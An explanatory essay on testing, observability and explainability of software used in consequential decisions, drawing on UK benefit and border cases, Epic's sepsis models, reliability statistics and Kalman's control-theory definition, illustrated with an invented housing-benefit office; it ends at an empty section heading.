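# Observability, explainability and operational readiness of software that makes consequential decisions

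## Software inside institutional decisions

Courts, benefit offices, banks, hospitals and employers use software to make decisions about people or to shape their staff's decisions. Institutions normally test such software before they use it, to check that it gives the right output on the cases the testers try. Observability is the extent to which people can work out what the running system did, and what was going on inside it, from the data it produces. A system is explainable if someone can give a person a true and usable account of why it produced a particular output. Operational readiness depends as much on the institution as on the software, and it requires staff to have shown that they can run the system, correct its mistakes and carry on deciding cases if they have to switch it off.

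Software can do well on observability, explainability or operational readiness and badly on the other two. The Australian government's technical standard for AI has 148 criteria, with separate entries for functional testing, logging, auditability, explainability, readiness checks before release and monitoring afterwards. It requires agencies to explain the system, including its limitations, but only recommends explaining its outputs to the people who use it.

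### What makes a decision consequential

A consequential decision is one that materially affects a person's money, liberty, health, work, housing or legal position, such as refusing someone a mortgage.

Lawmakers differ slightly on which decisions to cover. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, whose duties begin in January 2027, covers decisions about access to education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services, including public benefits. It also covers prices and terms so poor that they shut a person out in practice. It excludes routine scheduling, advertising and activities relating to fraud-prevention technology. Bail and sentencing don't clearly fall within any of the listed categories.

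UK data protection law uses the term "significant decision" for one with a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the law's regulator, gives examples in draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM). *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* lists refusing housing support, setting a benefit amount and automatically refusing online credit. It says freezing a bank account on suspicion of fraud can also be significant, so the same freeze might fall inside the British term and outside the Colorado one. The British reading is closer to the ordinary sense of the word, since a person whose money stops is left equally short whether the institution's reason is fraud control or eligibility.

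### How software enters a decision

Sometimes the software makes the decision itself. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's system sets a customer's credit limit in real time, and nobody reviews the case unless the customer challenges the result. UK law calls a decision "solely automated" when no human is meaningfully involved. Under the ICO's strict reading of "meaningful", designing the system does not count. A person must consider each case, rather than spot-check a few, before the decision takes effect, and must have the authority to change it.

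Elsewhere the software recommends and an official decides. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays advances to people who cannot wait for their first regular payment of Universal Credit, a means-tested benefit. In 2024–25 it paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an entry in the government's register of algorithms, software estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent and refers high-risk requests to an official, who approves or declines them. DWP says that a human always makes the payment decision. But according to the same entry, some requests are "approved automatically", so the human decision seems to apply only to requests picked out by the model or some other control.

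Being picked out has a cost of its own. Officials who approved a referred request did so with a median delay one day longer than for an automatic approval. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* adds that the model referred too many older claimants and non-UK nationals, who were then likelier to have to find extra evidence. (The National Audit Office, or NAO, audits UK government spending.)

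A recommendation's influence depends on the people who receive it. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they attributed it to the tool's reliance on history and lack of context, and they seldom changed a decision to match the score. The study covers only one profession, whose members are used to arguing over cases, and an official clearing a long queue might well behave differently.

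Software influences a decision least visibly when it supplies a fact that everyone downstream treats as settled. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes a large recent case. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, also pays child benefit, which is broadly for UK residents. It used Home Office travel records to find claimants who appeared to have left the country. The records cover intended travel, so someone who cancelled a trip could appear to have left. People who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home across the land border from Ireland could appear never to have returned.

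HMRC knew that the records alone could not establish residency. In a 2024 pilot, its staff first checked payroll tax records for signs of a current UK job, which removed 12% of the matches. For the full rollout in 2025, HMRC had to use temporary staff, judged the payroll check too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process. It then opened 23,794 enquiries, stopping each claimant's payments at once and writing to ask for proof of residence. The National Audit Office estimates that 38% of the matches HMRC investigated involved ineligible claimants. In 59%, HMRC either confirmed that the claimant was eligible or dropped the case after a payroll check. The figure was 46% in the pilot. HMRC attributes the difference to letting people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, so a few of the 59% may not have been entitled. Even so, thousands of eligible families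 lost their payments because of a data match and got them back only after they or HMRC disproved it.

A wrong record is hard to remove when the staff using it cannot change it. In October 2024 the Home Office replaced a border control system with Helios, and officers could no longer get wrong records corrected in real time. The ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* reports that in the first ten days staff sent 87 correction requests to a team that could no longer act on them. Staff raised more than 6,500 incidents after the Home Office set up a temporary reporting route, and by March 2026 the Home Office had removed around 5,000 incorrect records. Meanwhile, some people had faced detention for extra checks because of wrong information.

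Courts can make such facts even harder to challenge. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that courts in England and Wales presume under common law that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The best-known example of software output being treated as settled fact is Horizon, the Post Office accounting system whose branch shortfalls prosecutors presented as missing money.

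### Three kinds of software

Some software follows rules that people write in a document called a specification and programmers turn into code. One such rule might be to pay no benefit if savings exceed a certain limit. A rules engine is a program that applies such rules to one case after another. Given the same inputs and the same version of the software (its state at a given time, usually numbered), it should produce the same output, and a patient reader with the specification can check the result by hand. Rules engines do not require artificial intelligence, and the ICO's *What is ADM?* points out that automated decisions need not involve it. The regulator suggests that a system applying a simple rule set by a human, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, may not be making a decision of its own. This distinction affects which legal duties apply, but a tenant whose benefit is cut by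 a rule loses the same money either way.

To build a statistical model, developers collect past cases with known outcomes and fit a formula to them, rather than writing the rule themselves. The formula turns the features of a new case into a score or a category. When a computer does the fitting, people usually call it machine learning. DWP's advances model was built this way, from the recorded outcomes of earlier advances. A score from such a model reflects how similar cases turned out in the past. The ICO warns that what is true of a large group may not be true of an individual in it, and that predictions always have a margin of error. The formula can also change without a change in the law, because DWP retrains its model if performance falls significantly or a fairness assessment finds disparities between groups.

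A language model is also statistical, but its developers train it on very large amounts of text, and it produces text in response to written instructions, called prompts. An official might use one to summarise a case file or draft a letter. An agent is a language model connected to other software so that it can act. For example, it can look up a record, use the result to choose a next step, and send a message. The same request can produce different answers on different days, and a supplier can replace the underlying model without the institution changing anything. The UK government's *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026), a reference model for public bodies, therefore treats prompt edits and suppliers' model changes as updates that need checking, and forbids silent updates. The Colorado General Assembly excluded tools that people use solely to summarise or organise information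 for human review. That exclusion seems broad, because a summary that omits a claimant's disability can change what the claimant receives, even if it contains no score or recommendation.

### Who needs to see into the system

Four parties need to see what a system is doing in production, the engineers' term for live use on real cases, and each needs different information from it.

The person an institution makes a decision about needs to know what it decided, what information it used, why it decided that way, and how to contest the result. Under the Colorado act, the institution must send a plain-language description of an adverse decision, and of the technology's part in it, within thirty days. The person may then ask for the system's name and version and the sources of the data, correct factual errors, and request a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The right to correct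 errors does not cover scores or predictions, which may be what the person disputes.

Officials who use the output need to know what it means and where it is weak, and they need enough evidence of their own to disagree with it. The Colorado General Assembly includes this in its definition of meaningful human review, which requires a reviewer to have training and authority, look at primary evidence, understand the principal factors behind the output and not default to it. DWP takes the opposite approach with its advances model. To keep officials from relying on the risk rating, it does not show them the rating or tell them that the model made the referral, and it mixes control cases in with the high-risk ones. This is a reasonable guard against bias, but it leaves officials unable to tell whether a referral made sense, so someone else has to check the referrals.

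The team or supplier that runs the system needs to know which version handled which cases, what data went in, what the system did with it and whether anything has changed. Much of this information comes from logs, the time-stamped records that a program writes as it runs. The work is often split between the organisation that builds the software and the one that uses it. The Colorado act requires the builder to tell the user about known limitations and material updates, because the user cannot watch for a change it does not know about.

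Courts, auditors and regulators sometimes review decisions years later, and they need records good enough that they do not have to take the institution's word. Colorado requires institutions to keep compliance records, which may include version identifiers and logs of changes, for at least three years after a decision. The National Audit Office lacked adequate records in its child benefit investigation. HMRC had sent a 14-page letter with over 70 standard questions to travellers to most European countries, but could not tell the auditor what proportion of its enquiries concerned these travellers or how long it took on average to reinstate a payment.

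### An invented housing-benefit office

Suppose that a housing-benefit office makes 20,000 decisions a week, or a little over a million a year. A rules engine computes each weekly award as the sum of two amounts:

award = housing part + supplement

The housing part depends on the claimant's rent and income. The supplement is for claimants in certain circumstances, such as disability. A claimant with a housing part of £120 and a supplement of £25 receives £145 a week, and no official looks at the total before the office pays it. Separately, a statistical model gives every claim a risk score. Claims that score above a threshold go to investigators, who may leave the award unchanged, reduce it or stop it.

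The rules engine therefore makes the decisions, and the risk score serves as a recommendation. The office's stored figures can also be treated as settled facts, for instance when a debt team looks up an old award to work out what a claimant has to repay. Small faults matter at this scale because an error in one decision in a thousand affects 20 people every week. If the error is a missing supplement, the claimant above receives £120, which looks like an ordinary amount on a screen.

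The risk score has a real counterpart. DWP's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy initiative for the financial year ending March 2027* (2026) describes a monthly file that gives councils a score for each live housing benefit claim in their area. DWP pays councils an average of £30.13 for each full review of a claim. They do not have to follow the order of the scores, and DWP asks them to use local knowledge when choosing cases. The model rates people in supported and temporary accommodation as riskier than average, but DWP says councils need not pick them for review for that reason. In the invented office, by contrast, a claim that passes the threshold goes to an investigator without any official having chosen it.

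## What a passed test shows and what it leaves open

Before the invented housing-benefit office starts using its rules engine, a tester might enter a claim with a housing part of £120 and a disability supplement of £25 and check that the program awards £145. The claim is the test's input. The environment is everything else that can affect the result, such as the software's settings, the date and the records already in the database. The test oracle is whatever the tester uses to judge whether the output is right, which here is the £145 she worked out by hand.

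*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines an oracle as a function that accepts or rejects a sequence of actions on a system and responses observed from it. The function is partial, so it returns no verdict for some sequences. The survey also defines a "ground truth" oracle, which is always right, but adds that nobody can know it except in trivial cases. A passed test therefore shows that one output, in one environment, agreed with an oracle that could be wrong.

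### The gaps behind a pass

The most familiar gap is the cases that nobody tried. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a household produce more than a million combinations. Engineers who test a bridge with ten tonnes can reasonably infer that it will hold nine, but software testers can't make the same kind of inference. A rules engine can give the right result for savings of £15,999 and £16,001 and the wrong one for exactly £16,000.

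Some cases have no usable oracle. An official can work out an award from the regulations, but nobody can look up the right risk score for a claim. The office could compare scores with what investigators later found, though only for the claims they investigated. When testers lack an oracle, they often fall back on a weak one. They may count a crash as a failure and anything else as a pass, which misses an award of £120 that should have been £145. Or they may compare the new version's output with the old version's, which treats the old version's mistakes as correct.

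The specification can itself be wrong. Testers usually take the expected output from the same specification the programmers worked from, so if it misstates the law, a program that follows it will pass the test while giving the wrong answer. HMRC's child benefit checks went wrong in roughly this way. Even software that matched every travel record correctly would have picked out the wrong families, because the mistake was to treat a missing return flight as a sign of emigration.

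Finally, the test environment may differ from the real one. A test database tends to hold invented claimants with tidy records, while the live one holds people with two open tenancies or no recorded date of birth. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that a program's reliability depends on its setting, and that the same operating system fails much more often at some sites than at others. They knew of no way to predict reliability in one setting from results in another. The setting also includes an institution's procedures. HMRC moved its payroll check after the pilot, so the pilot had tested a somewhat different process.

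### How much a run of passes shows

Statistics can quantify the first gap, the untried cases. Suppose the office draws *n* cases at random from the system's operational profile, which describes the kinds of cases it handles in real use and how often each occurs. Suppose also that each case has the same probability *p* of producing a wrong decision. One case passes with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) uses the complement, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is the probability of at least one failure.

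After *n* passes and no failures, the tester wants to know how large *p* could still be. The usual convention is to rule out any value of *p* that would have produced such a clean run less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very nearly −3. With 3,000 passes, the bound is 0.1%, or 20 wrong decisions among the office's 20,000 a week. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but a system that got 20 decisions wrong every week, over a thousand a year, would pass a test of this size about one time in twenty.

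| Random cases, all passed | Upper bound on failure rate | Wrong decisions a week at that rate | Hours of checking at ten minutes a case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1% | 200 | 50 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 | 500 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2 | 5,000 |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 1 | 10,000 |

The main obstacle is working out the right answers by hand. A computer can run 60,000 housing-benefit claims quickly, but an official would need about six years to work out the correct result for every claim.

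The bound also applies only to the average error rate across all claimants, and errors can be concentrated in a small group. If 1% of claimants live in supported accommodation, a random sample of 3,000 contains about 30 of them. If all 30 pass, the upper bound on that group's error rate is still roughly 10%. The office could therefore report an overall rate below 0.1% while getting nearly one in ten of these claimants' awards wrong. To estimate the group's error rate more precisely, it would have to sample these claimants separately and in larger numbers.

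If a case fails and the programmers repair the fault, the count of passed cases should strictly go back to zero. Littlewood and Strigini explain that a repair can introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, and that the only evidence against this is a long failure-free run of the repaired program. Teams repair and release software all the time, so the version in use has often passed far fewer cases than the project's total suggests.

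This arithmetic doesn't work for hand-picked cases, because a hand-picked set has no known relation to the operational profile. Testers still have good reasons to pick by hand, since they find more faults per hour by aiming at boundaries and at combinations that broke earlier versions. Suppose the engine mishandles claimants whose rent changes midweek, and there are 100 such claims a week, or 0.5% of the total. A tester who never thought of midweek changes could write 3,000 cases, see them all pass and quote a bound of 0.1%, when the true rate is five times higher. A random sample of 3,000 would contain about 15 of these claims, and the chance of it containing none is about three in ten million. Three thousand slight variations on a dozen claims are no better than the hand-picked set. Even a random sample describes only the period it came from, and the mix of claims can change over time.

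### Claims of very high reliability

Littlewood and Strigini considered software for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants, where designers may have to keep dangerous failures below one in a billion hours. They concluded that an observer with no prior opinion who has watched a program run for *t*₀ hours without failing should put the probability of at least *t* more hours without failure at *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). This is one half when *t* equals *t*₀, so a thousand hours without failure give only an even chance of another thousand. An even chance of a billion hours without failure requires a billion hours of testing without failure, which would take more than 100,000 years.

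By the same reasoning, if the program passes 3,000 test cases, the housing-benefit office has an even chance of getting through its next 3,000 decisions, less than a working day's worth, without a failure. Someone who already had good reason to trust the program could expect better odds. But Littlewood and Strigini found that for very high levels of reliability, nearly all the confidence has to come from those prior reasons, which need evidence of their own.

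Finding and repairing faults during testing improves reliability less and less as testing continues. In one command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure was about 289 units after 40 failures and repairs, which took 6,380 units of running time. After 130 failures and a total of 74,364 units, the estimate had risen to 1,054. Reliability had improved less than fourfold for almost twelve times the testing. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and those that remain rarely cause failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

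Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. They calculated that testers should expect to wait 1,141,550 years to see one failure if they run a single copy, or 114 years if they run 10,000 copies at once.

These results don't rule out useful testing of benefit software, since nobody expects a benefit office to make only one error in a billion. Butler and Finelli also found that testing takes far less time for systems that rarely receive inputs, because testers can run them much faster than in real use. If each test takes a tenth of a second, meeting their requirement takes over a million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, but 16 days for one that receives a single input a month. They warn, though, that someone must also judge whether each answer is right, which can take far longer than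 producing it. Benefit claims are slow inputs in their sense, so computing time is hardly a problem for the office, and most of the difficulty is in judging the answers.

### Faults that run without showing

A test can run faulty code and still pass. In *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research*, Voas and Miller set out three conditions for a fault to become visible. The input must cause the program to execute the faulty code, the faulty code must put a wrong value into the program's internal state (the values it holds at that moment), and the wrong value must carry through to the output. If any condition fails, the output is right and the fault stays hidden, which engineers call fault masking.

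Suppose the office's risk model uses the number of months since a claimant last moved, and the code treats a missing date as zero months. The fault executes only for claims with no date, say 5% of them. It corrupts the internal state only if the claimant did not move this month, say in 80% of those claims. So 4% of all claims carry a wrong value. But the office uses the score only to decide whether to refer a claim to an investigator, by comparing it with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.70 and the error raises a score from 0.40 to 0.55, the office does not refer the claim either way, and the test passes. If the error pushes the score across the threshold in 2% of the affected claims, the fault changes the referral decision for 0.08% of all claims, or 16 a week.

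In a random test of 3,000 claims, a tester who sees only the referrals should expect two or three wrong ones and has about a 9% chance of seeing none, while a tester who can see the number of months should expect about 120 wrong values. The fault can also become much more harmful without a change to the code. If the office lowers its threshold to 0.50, it will start referring the claimant whose score should have been 0.40.

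In *PIE*, Voas (1992) proposed a way to estimate how likely a program is to hide its faults. As Voas and Miller describe it, the tester first records what share of random inputs reach a given line of code. Next, the tester alters the line and counts how often the program's internal state changes. Finally, the tester overwrites a stored value with a random one, lets the program continue and counts how often the output changes. If the output changes in three runs out of ten, the estimate for this last step is 0.3. A line that scores low on any of the steps could contain a fault that ordinary testing would rarely expose.

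Voas and Miller also give a rough warning sign that can be checked without an experiment, a high ratio of possible inputs to possible outputs. A risk model that reduces dozens of facts to "refer" or "do not refer" has a very high ratio, and many different internal errors lead to the same answer. Voas and Miller recommend that each part of a program reveal as much of its internal state as practical, although programmers are usually taught to hide it. A system can pass all its tests without revealing this state, which is one reason a pass does not imply observability.

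### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better if clinicians treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

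Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on past records from the University of Michigan's hospitals. They compared the scores the model had calculated every 15 minutes with later evidence of sepsis in 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. They identified sepsis from federal surveillance criteria and from diagnostic codes backed by clinical signs, and found it in 2,552 stays, or 7%.

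The AUC was 0.63. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 patients with sepsis (67%). Clinicians would have had to examine about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis. The model did flag 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

The gap came largely from the oracle. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. He says that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition. The difference matters a great deal because a model can do well against Epic's oracle by picking up signs that doctors are already worried, which does not help the doctors.

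The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 adults that supports this reading. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 62% when they counted only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they counted only scores from before a clinician ordered a blood culture.

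Performance also varied by hospital. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, combined three studies of this first version and found an average AUC of 0.65, with a range of 0.54 to 0.72 at individual hospitals. Results from three sites were evidently a poor guide to performance at the rest.

Epic released a second version in 2022, with a new statistical method, an international consensus definition of sepsis and the option of adjusting the model to each hospital's records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, in line with or above Epic's own figures, and it fell only slightly when calculated from scores recorded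 before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. The second version is a real improvement, but at a threshold that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients who triggered an alert had sepsis, and the threshold needed to catch that share varied from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

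The choice of oracle still changes the result. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, scored the second version of the model against three established definitions, using the same 198,494 visits. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition, and the number of patients counted as having sepsis ranged from 2,366 to 5,832. Further testing cannot settle which figure is right, because clinicians have not agreed on what the model should predict.

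Epic's separate sepsis model for children is now the subject of the same dispute. According to TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases*, researchers who studied 166,943 emergency visits in New York found that the model caught 36% of 189 sepsis cases and did worse for Black children. Epic replied that the researchers had used different criteria for sepsis from the model's, and that children with sepsis at an Atlanta hospital system received fluids faster after staff began using the model. A hospital needs to know both the researchers' findings and Epic's reply, but neither replaces checking the model on its own patients.

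### Formal verification and better test suites

Several better testing methods reduce these problems but do not eliminate them.

Larger and more varied test suites reach more of the untried cases, and a random sample from the operational profile gives a bound on what remains. Metamorphic testing helps where there is no oracle to give the correct output for a single input. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a known effect and checks the relation between the two outputs. For example, if a claimant's rent rises and nothing else changes, the housing part of the award should not fall. But an error that affects both runs equally will pass. If the engine omits the £25 supplement each time, the award still moves in the right direction when the rent rises.

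Formal verification goes further than testing. Engineers write the specification in mathematical form and prove that the program meets it for every permitted input. A successful proof leaves no case unchecked within its scope, and no masked fault that could later produce an output that violates the specification. This is a large gain for a rules engine. If the law sets a savings limit of £16,000, a proof can establish that the program applies it correctly at, below and above that amount.

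In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini accepted that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they thought no such problems existed yet. Proof tools have improved greatly since then, but their more basic objection still holds. A proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may not match the world. A proof that the engine follows the office's specification does not show that the specification follows the law, or that the rent on file is the rent the claimant pays.

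Proof is less useful for statistical models, because nobody can write down a formula for the correct risk score. Engineers can sometimes prove narrower properties, such as that a higher income never raises a claimant's score, but they cannot prove from the code that the claimants with high scores are the ones whose claims contain errors.

People who know what the software is for have to find the errors in its specification. In the housing-benefit office, this might be a welfare lawyer who checks the rules against the regulations, or a caseworker who notices that a category of tenant is missing. Testing the system in its environment requires a trial where the institution will use it. Dutta and colleagues ran such a trial at nine hospitals by letting the sepsis model score real patients without showing clinicians the results, which is known as shadow running. They still had to choose a definition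 of sepsis before they could say how well the model had performed.

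## Observability and why passing tests does not provide it

Voas and Miller wanted each part of a program to expose its internal state, because a program can give the right answer even when an internal value is wrong. Control engineers have a similar problem because they can't measure everything inside an aircraft or a chemical plant. They need to know whether the quantities they can measure are enough to work out the rest. Rudolf Kalman put this question in mathematical form in *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960) and called the property observability.

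### Kalman's definition

Kalman defined the state of a system as the smallest collection of numbers someone needs to know now to predict its later behaviour. Its outputs are the quantities people can measure directly. The system is completely observable if measuring its outputs for a finite time is enough to determine its state exactly.

The state of a car moving along a straight road at a constant speed consists of its position and its speed. Two readings of its position a second apart also give its speed, so the car is observable from its position. A speedometer isn't enough to make the car observable, because speed readings alone don't show where it is.

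Kalman worked with linear systems, in which each new value is a weighted sum of the old ones. If nothing acts on such a system from outside, two equations describe it:

*x*(*k* + 1) = *A* *x*(*k*)

*y*(*k*) = *C* *x*(*k*)

Here *x*(*k*) is the state at step *k*, a list of *n* numbers, and *y*(*k*) is the output. The matrix *A*, a table of weights, turns one state into the next, and the matrix *C* turns the state into the output. The first output is *C* *x*(0), the second is *CA* *x*(0), the third is *CA*² *x*(0), and so on. Each output therefore gives an equation in the same unknown, the starting state *x*(0).

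Whether these equations are enough depends on the rank of the matrix formed by stacking the rows of *C*, *CA*, *CA*² and so on up to *CA*^(*n* − 1). The rank is the largest number of rows that are independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others. Finding *n* unknown numbers takes *n* independent equations, so the system is observable exactly when the rank is *n*. Measuring for longer does not raise the rank, because every later row is a combination of these. Kalman gives the condition in this form in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (1963).

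### Two parts and one total

In the invented housing-benefit office, an award is the sum of a housing part and a supplement, so its state has two numbers. Suppose that neither part changes from week to week and that the rules engine emits only the total. *C* and *CA* are then both the row (1, 1), so the matrix they form has rank 1, and observability requires rank 2. A claimant with a housing part of £100 and a supplement of £20 gets the same £120 every week as a claimant with £110 and £10, so the totals cannot distinguish them, however many weeks are recorded. If the engine also emits the housing part, *C* gains the row (1, 0) and the rank rises to 2. Subtracting the housing part from the total then gives the supplement.

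The hidden split matters once the claimants' circumstances change. Suppose both should have had £100 plus a £20 supplement. The second award then contained two errors that cancelled out, and a test that compared totals would have passed. When both claimants stop qualifying for the supplement, the first award falls to £100 and the second to £110, so the office starts overpaying the second claimant by £10 a week.

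Some changes make a system observable. If the office raises housing parts by 10% in April and leaves supplements alone, *CA* becomes (1.1, 1) and the rank is 2. The total is £130 before the rise and £131 after it, and anyone who knows about the rise can work out both parts from these two totals. But if the office rounds its totals to the nearest pound, the difference between them can be wrong by £1, and the calculated housing part by £10. The rank condition gives only a yes or a no, so a system can satisfy it and still be hard to read in practice.

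Kalman also proved in his 1963 paper that a tester who feeds inputs to a linear system starting at rest, and records its outputs, can identify only the part of the system that the inputs can affect and the outputs can reveal. The rest can still do damage. He describes an analogue computer with an unstable hidden part that magnifies small disturbances unnoticed until the machine exceeds its working range and stops functioning.

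### Metrics, logs and traces

Software engineers borrowed Kalman's term "observability" for programs in live use. Such programs can emit data about themselves, called telemetry, which engineers usually sort into metrics, logs and traces. *TopoEvo* (2026), a paper on diagnosing faults in software made up of many small services, defines all three.

Suppose the rules engine queries a separate disability register to check whether a claimant qualifies for the supplement. If no reply arrives within two seconds, the engine treats the answer as no. Each week, 20 claimants lose £25 this way. This is a silent failure, a wrong result that looks normal and raises no error.

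A metric is a number measured at regular times, such as decisions per hour or the average award. Metrics take little storage and are good for spotting sudden, widespread changes. Here the average award falls by 2.5p (20 × £25, spread over 20,000 decisions), too little to distinguish from ordinary variation. A metric for register timeouts would show that a few queries get no reply, but not which claimants were affected or that they had lost money.

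Logs record individual events, with only the details a programmer thought to include. The engine's log might contain the claim number and the words "award calculated, £120". An official could use this entry to find out what the office decided for one claimant, but not whether she should have had a supplement.

A trace follows one request through all the services that handle it, and records how long each step took and which step called which. In this case it would show the engine waiting two seconds for the register, getting no reply and calculating the award anyway. An engineer could find the cause quickly from the trace, but nothing in it shows that the claimant is disabled, so someone has to suspect that award first. Traces also take up space, and if the office kept only one in a hundred, it would have a trace for one of the affected claimants about every five weeks.

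O'Reilly's *The Need for Observability* points out that having all three does not make a system observable. If the office collected millions of log lines and traces that omitted both parts of the award, it could not use them to tell £100 plus £20 from £110 plus £10.

### Questions nobody foresaw

O'Reilly's *What Is Observability?* defines observability in software as how well people can understand any state a system gets into, however strange, without releasing new code. The condition about new code matters because new code can record only what happens after its release. An engineer with a slow website can add a measurement and wait for the site to slow down again, but a claimant who received too little in March needs an explanation of what happened in March.

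The chapter comes from people who sell observability tools, but simple arithmetic supports its case for detailed data. Suppose the office wants to know what the claimants who lost their supplements have in common. If it relies on metrics, it must have chosen the groupings beforehand. Counting every combination of 50 local offices, 12 types of tenancy, 10 software versions and 7 days of the week would take 42,000 counters, more than twice the number of decisions in a week. Those counters still wouldn't show that a fault affected people with hyphenated surnames.

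If the office instead keeps one detailed record for each decision, it can group and count the cases by anything in the record, including details nobody thought important at the time. It couldn't recover those details from counts alone. Engineers say such data has high cardinality, because fields like the claim number take many different values, and high dimensionality, because each record has many fields.

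At 10 kilobytes a decision, the benefit office would produce about 10 gigabytes of data a year, which fits on a memory stick, so it could keep the full detail of every decision. The usual objection to keeping everything is the volume of data, which may force a company that handles a million requests a second to discard most of the detail.

Privacy is a more serious problem. A record detailed enough for unforeseen questions will contain rents, incomes and disabilities, and many engineers and outside suppliers may be able to search it. *Can Large Language Models Generate Observability-Aware Code?* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes guidance for AI coding tools to keep both sensitive and high-cardinality data out of telemetry, which partly contradicts O'Reilly's advice. The office could compromise by putting only a claim reference in the telemetry and keeping personal details in a separate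 store with tighter access. Investigations would then take longer, but fewer people would see a claimant's medical information.

### How monitoring differs

Monitoring means watching chosen measurements for problems that somebody foresaw. The office might set an alert for when more than 1% of register queries time out. According to *Tracing and Metrics Design Patterns for Monitoring Cloud-native Applications* (2025), monitoring identifies what went wrong, and observability lets people understand why. This slightly overstates what monitoring does, because the missing supplements would never trigger the office's alert and its staff would not even learn what had gone wrong.

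In the talk *Observability-Driven Development*, Majors (2018) says that a team has an observable system when it can quickly track down any problem it did not anticipate. She had worked at Parse, a platform for app developers, where engineers took hours or days to diagnose an unfamiliar problem. She says this fell to minutes or seconds once they could search their data with a tool from Facebook. This is one engineer's recollection, and she co-founded a company that sells similar tools.

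Monitoring everything can produce many false alarms. If the office checks 100 measurements every hour, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of crossing its threshold in a normal hour, staff will get more than two false alarms a day on average. Majors says that tending such alarms burns people out without making the system better. Staff who have dismissed several hundred of them may well dismiss a real one. Detailed records don't cause this problem, because nobody has to read them until a question comes up. But the office still needs an alert or a complaint to start an investigation.

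### Where the analogy with control theory breaks down

Kalman's definition assumes that engineers know *A* and *C*. Nobody has equations like these for a whole benefits system, whose state is not a short list of numbers. Kalman's definition also requires only that the measurements be sufficient in principle, while the software definition requires that people can get an answer with the tools they have. A system that writes every internal value to an enormous file that nobody can search would meet Kalman's definition but not the software one.

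If any two starting states of a linear system eventually produce different outputs, the outputs are enough to identify the starting state. Programs can lack this property. As *Inexhaustible uncertainty* explains, Edward Moore found a machine with a finite number of states in which, for any two states, some experiment can tell them apart, but no experiment can determine which state the machine started in. Each input changes the state, so an input that distinguishes one pair of states can make another pair permanently indistinguishable.

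Measuring a program can change how it runs. Writing logs slows it down, and a full log disk can stop it. Some faults depend on exact timing and disappear when engineers turn on extra logging to look for them. Officials may also start to overrule the software less if their office counts how often each of them does so. It is therefore better to decide what to record before the final tests and leave the recording on, so that the office tests the system in the form it will use.

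For decisions about people, the biggest difference is that Kalman's state includes information about the past only if someone needs it to predict the future. Suppose an official wrongly cuts a claimant's award in March and restores it in April with the arrears. By May, the numbers that determine her future awards are the same as if nothing had happened. But she may have fallen behind on her rent, and a tribunal would want to know about the cut.

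### Deleting the telemetry

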